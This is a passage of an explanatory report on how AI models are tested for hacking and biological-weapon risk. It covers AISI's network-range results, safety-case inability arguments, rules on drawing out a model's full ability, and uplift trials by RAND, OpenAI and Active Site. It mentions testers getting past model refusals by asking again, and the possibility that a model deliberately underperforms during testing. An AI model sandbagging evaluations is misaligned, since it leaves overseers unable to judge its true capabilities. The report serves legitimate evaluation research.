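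That figure applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the range also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

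### Why a newer model's success doesn't overturn an older one's failure

In Naptime, Glazunov and Brand changed the set-up and kept the model, so GPT-4 Turbo's success with tools proved that its earlier failure had not measured its ability. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed and a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded. That success does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have done better, because GPT-5.6 Sol may simply be worse at hacking.

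The Astra results make Sol's failure somewhat more informative because they act as a positive control, showing that the range has a solution and that a capable model can find it in AISI's set-up. Sol also failed despite the accidental head start. But a set-up that suits one model may not suit another, and according to Thesis9, AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Only re-testing Sol under those conditions could show whether it would.

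The top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already placed Sol below that level in the system card for GPT-5.6, which reported that the model had been unable to carry out such attacks on its own in testing. That claim covers only what happened in the tests, and Sol's failure on Zero Energy is consistent with it.

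Two outside tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to conflict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but reported no successful attacks "against fully hardened targets". In a later AISI test, the model took over a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. Both results can be right, because the targets were different and the model had extra access in Zero Energy. But they show how much depends on what testers count as "hardened". Before the model's release, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out the Critical level, which was a safer way to report uncertain evidence than saying that nobody had yet shown the model to be Critical.

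### What an inability argument requires

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous skill, and so could not cause the relevant harm even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for this argument to work for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, that a system's risk is acceptable.

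The template has several stages, and a gap at any of them means that a failed test is not good evidence of safety.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The developer describes who might misuse the model, how and against what. It must test at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, such as helping someone with a technical background but no security training to attack important infrastructure. If the model can't help even there, it is unlikely to help with anything harder.
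2. **Choose tasks that stand in for them.** Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score, but the developer has to show that failing them predicts failure in a real attack.
3. **Set a threshold.** The developer needs to know how people at different skill levels do on the same tasks without the model. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a score of 30% is harmless or equal to a trained beginner.
4. **Choose how to run the test.** A model working alone may do better or worse than a person using it as an assistant, so the developer may have to test both.
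5. **Show that the elicitation was good enough.** The developer has to rule out the possibility that better prompts, tools or training would have produced a much higher score.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Testers may need only a limited effort for a scenario involving a novice, but they need the best available methods for one involving a government with its own experts and data. To meet the strictest standard, Goemans and colleagues recommend giving the model tools and a scaffold, fine-tuning it on relevant examples, and improving the set-up on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Testers should document the process and have independent reviewers check both it and transcripts of individual runs. They should also track the techniques others use on similar models.

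The CyberSecEval 2 result would not have met this standard, because the model had no tools and could not reason in writing. The results on The Last Ones come closer, but the curve was still rising at the end of the budget, so it had not reached the point where more effort yields little. Even a flat curve could mislead, as GPT-4 Turbo's did with Meta's prompt, so the template has testers search for better methods as well as run the existing one for longer. A model may also deliberately underperform during a test. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely in the models of 2024 but possible in later ones.

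Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could still fail. A developer under commercial pressure might pick tasks that its model does badly on. Attackers may keep their best techniques secret, and some governments have collections of security flaws that no tester can use for fine-tuning. They suggest setting the threshold well below the level of real danger, so that a moderate improvement after release would not immediately make the model dangerous.

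The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions use probabilities. If an argument depends on five independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

A low score at release is hardest to defend as proof of safety when the model is open-weight. The developer can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it, and anyone can keep improving its tools and training for years. The score has to remain valid despite that work. AISI acknowledges that its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not tailor the set-up to them.

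### Rules on elicitation

Testers first have to avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill. A model that declines to attack a network gets the same score as one that doesn't know how, so AISI has developers' cyber safeguards switched off during its tests to measure the most a model can do. Irregular did the same in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and warned readers not to treat the results as a measure of the model with its safeguards on. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

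Some developers and regulators have put such practices into writing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, testers should approximate the full ability that the attackers they have in mind could draw out of a model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are expected to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, better prompts, more tools and more computing power during the test. At a minimum, their effort should match what the relevant attackers could manage and how people are likely to use the model.

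Neither document sets a number of attempts or tokens, so testers have to justify their own limits. For hacking, matching a realistic attacker requires a large budget. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so almost any criminal could afford many runs.

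## Trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

Testers can measure a model's hacking skill by letting it attack a practice network on its own, but making a biological weapon takes laboratory work that a chatbot can't do. The risk therefore depends on how much more people can achieve with the chatbot's help. Researchers measure this with uplift trials. They randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups must come from the model or from chance.

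In these trials, a null result is "no significant difference". Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the model has no effect. They usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. If it is higher, chance could plausibly explain the result, but the model may still have helped.

### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at RAND, a policy research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and RAND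 combined the two scores into a viability score from 1 to 9.

Plans scored an average of 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The main teams' scores ranged only from 1.98 to 5.11, so a benefit of about 0.8 would be fairly large, and the trial could not rule it out.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams, all with models. A team of experienced jailbreakers got the highest score of any team, 5.24, but it skipped a review stage that had lowered the other scores by more than 0.5 on average. Its members relied mainly on academic papers rather than the model. The two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models had the lowest and third-lowest scores.

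One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The trial therefore partly measured the model's refusals rather than its knowledge, which is a failure of elicitation. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that unsuitable participants or design flaws could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. They also say they did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

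Their main finding was nevertheless that attack planning "currently lies beyond" language models' "capability frontier as assistive tools". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a broader conclusion from RAND, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh thinks this may be an overstatement, because the teams only wrote plans.

### OpenAI's trial and the dispute over significance

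OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had the model as well as the internet. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks. Graders scored their answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

| Measure | Average gain for experts with GPT-4 | Average gain for students with GPT-4 |
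|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get past its refusals. The larger gain for experts may therefore come from the version they used rather than their expertise. The scoring could also have hidden some help. Walsh points out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones.

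The result depended on a statistical correction. When researchers run many tests, some will look significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared two groups of people on five tasks and five measures, which makes 50 combinations. Correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001 for a difference to be significant. OpenAI said in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant".

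Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because the trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. The correction also made real help much harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test at a threshold of 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the corrected threshold of 0.001, the gain would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

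Marcus's objection is sound, but some of his other arguments are weaker. He compares the fact that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks to five coin tosses landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain stronger experts could have led on every one. He also points out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a worrying score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five scores would still fall in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time.

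OpenAI does not appear to have answered Marcus directly, but it had already conceded part of his case in its report. The report warned that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in safety testing a missed danger may be much worse. It also said the trial could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" and said the evidence was inconclusive. Others went further. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news summary, described the additional risk as "negligible". A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks. Its author did acknowledge that the study could miss small effects, and later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

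### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists. It plays the same role as *q*₁, the chance that a test exposes an unsafe system. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. The number needed in each group is approximately

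*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.05 and 0.10, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The trial therefore needs about 864 people in total. A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, needs about 680, or 340 per group. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer people. By the same formula, a two-sided test needs about 138 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 15%, and about 73 to detect a rise from 5% to 20%.

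### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, rather than plan it on paper. They note that earlier hands-on trials were rare, and either had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Their trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Using low-risk materials, they attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

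The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them during the last few weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

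The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The table combines figures from the paper with figures from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (preliminary) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
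| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (additional) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), but two more successes in the AI group would have made its rate the higher one.

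Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the other group (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, and even this result would not have survived a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks. When they broke those tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one.

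After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI gave some benefit was 78% for the core tasks and 86% for a typical task.

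#### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected, and the success rate in the internet group was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

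The trial was much better at ruling out the large effect that many experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts before the results were known. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, four or fewer successes among the 77 people in the AI group would occur about once in a million trials, compared with about once in ten if the true rate had been 10%.

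Most of the forecasters who answered a second survey after the null result did not lower their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Among the 65 respondents, 30 left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Testing for a difference that matters

Active Site ran a superiority trial, which looks for evidence that AI helps. Such a trial starts by assuming no benefit, and a small or badly designed one will tend to fail to reject that assumption. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then assume the difference is at least that large unless the data rule it out. A trial that is too small will usually fail this test instead of appearing to show safety. Equivalence tests normally check both directions, but for safety only the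 upper limit on the benefit matters.

Suppose again that 5% of people succeed without AI, and that a rise of 5 percentage points would be dangerous. If AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out that rise, using a one-sided 5% threshold. If AI raises success by 1 point, the trial needs about 400 per group, because the true effect is closer to the 5-point rise it has to rule out.

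Whether the Active Site results would pass depends on the margin. A standard calculation from the four and five successes gives a 95% interval for AI's effect of about −10 to +7 percentage points, which rules out a rise of 15 points. But the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues wrote that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion" of complex procedures. Their data support this if a substantial increase is one as large as most forecasters expected, but not if it is a doubling. Active Site wrote more precisely in its summary that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

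Choosing the margin is harder than doing the statistics. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Marcus argued that even a tiny effect could be disastrous if it helped one group cause a pandemic. The forecasts offer one way to connect a trial result to harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A regulator could decide how much extra risk was acceptable and work back to a margin, although that margin would rest on opinion rather than measurement.

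### Whether the help was small or the trial missed it

Some evidence suggests that the models of 2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The AI group also became less convinced over time that AI was helping them. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach hands-on skills better than text, and that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next.

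The models helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on several sets of biology questions and coding tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But on one set of longer virology tasks, the two groups did about equally well. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), such results suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

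In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the Active Site participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. This weakens the null result as evidence about current models, though a novice with accurate instructions might still fail at the bench. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience as protection because they think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

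Other results were less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Writing a plan is only part of the work, so this result can be true even if the Active Site participants gained little. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion to RAND's earlier trial, although RAND published both. They argued from examples rather than a randomised comparison, and considered newer models.

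The trials may also have been too short, since an attacker could spend more than eight weeks learning. An attacker could also join others with different skills. Participants in the Active Site trial varied widely in how much they used AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. None of the three trials had a positive control, such as a group with an experienced tutor. If tutored novices also failed, the tasks would be too hard, or the time too short, for the trial to measure help from AI.

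Careful trials are also slow compared with AI development. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that companies launched four new leading models during the trial. The results appeared six months after the trial ended. Medicine has the same problem, and *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

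Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The proposal depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger, so, as Righetti acknowledges, it does not work for releases that a developer can't reverse, such as open-weight models.
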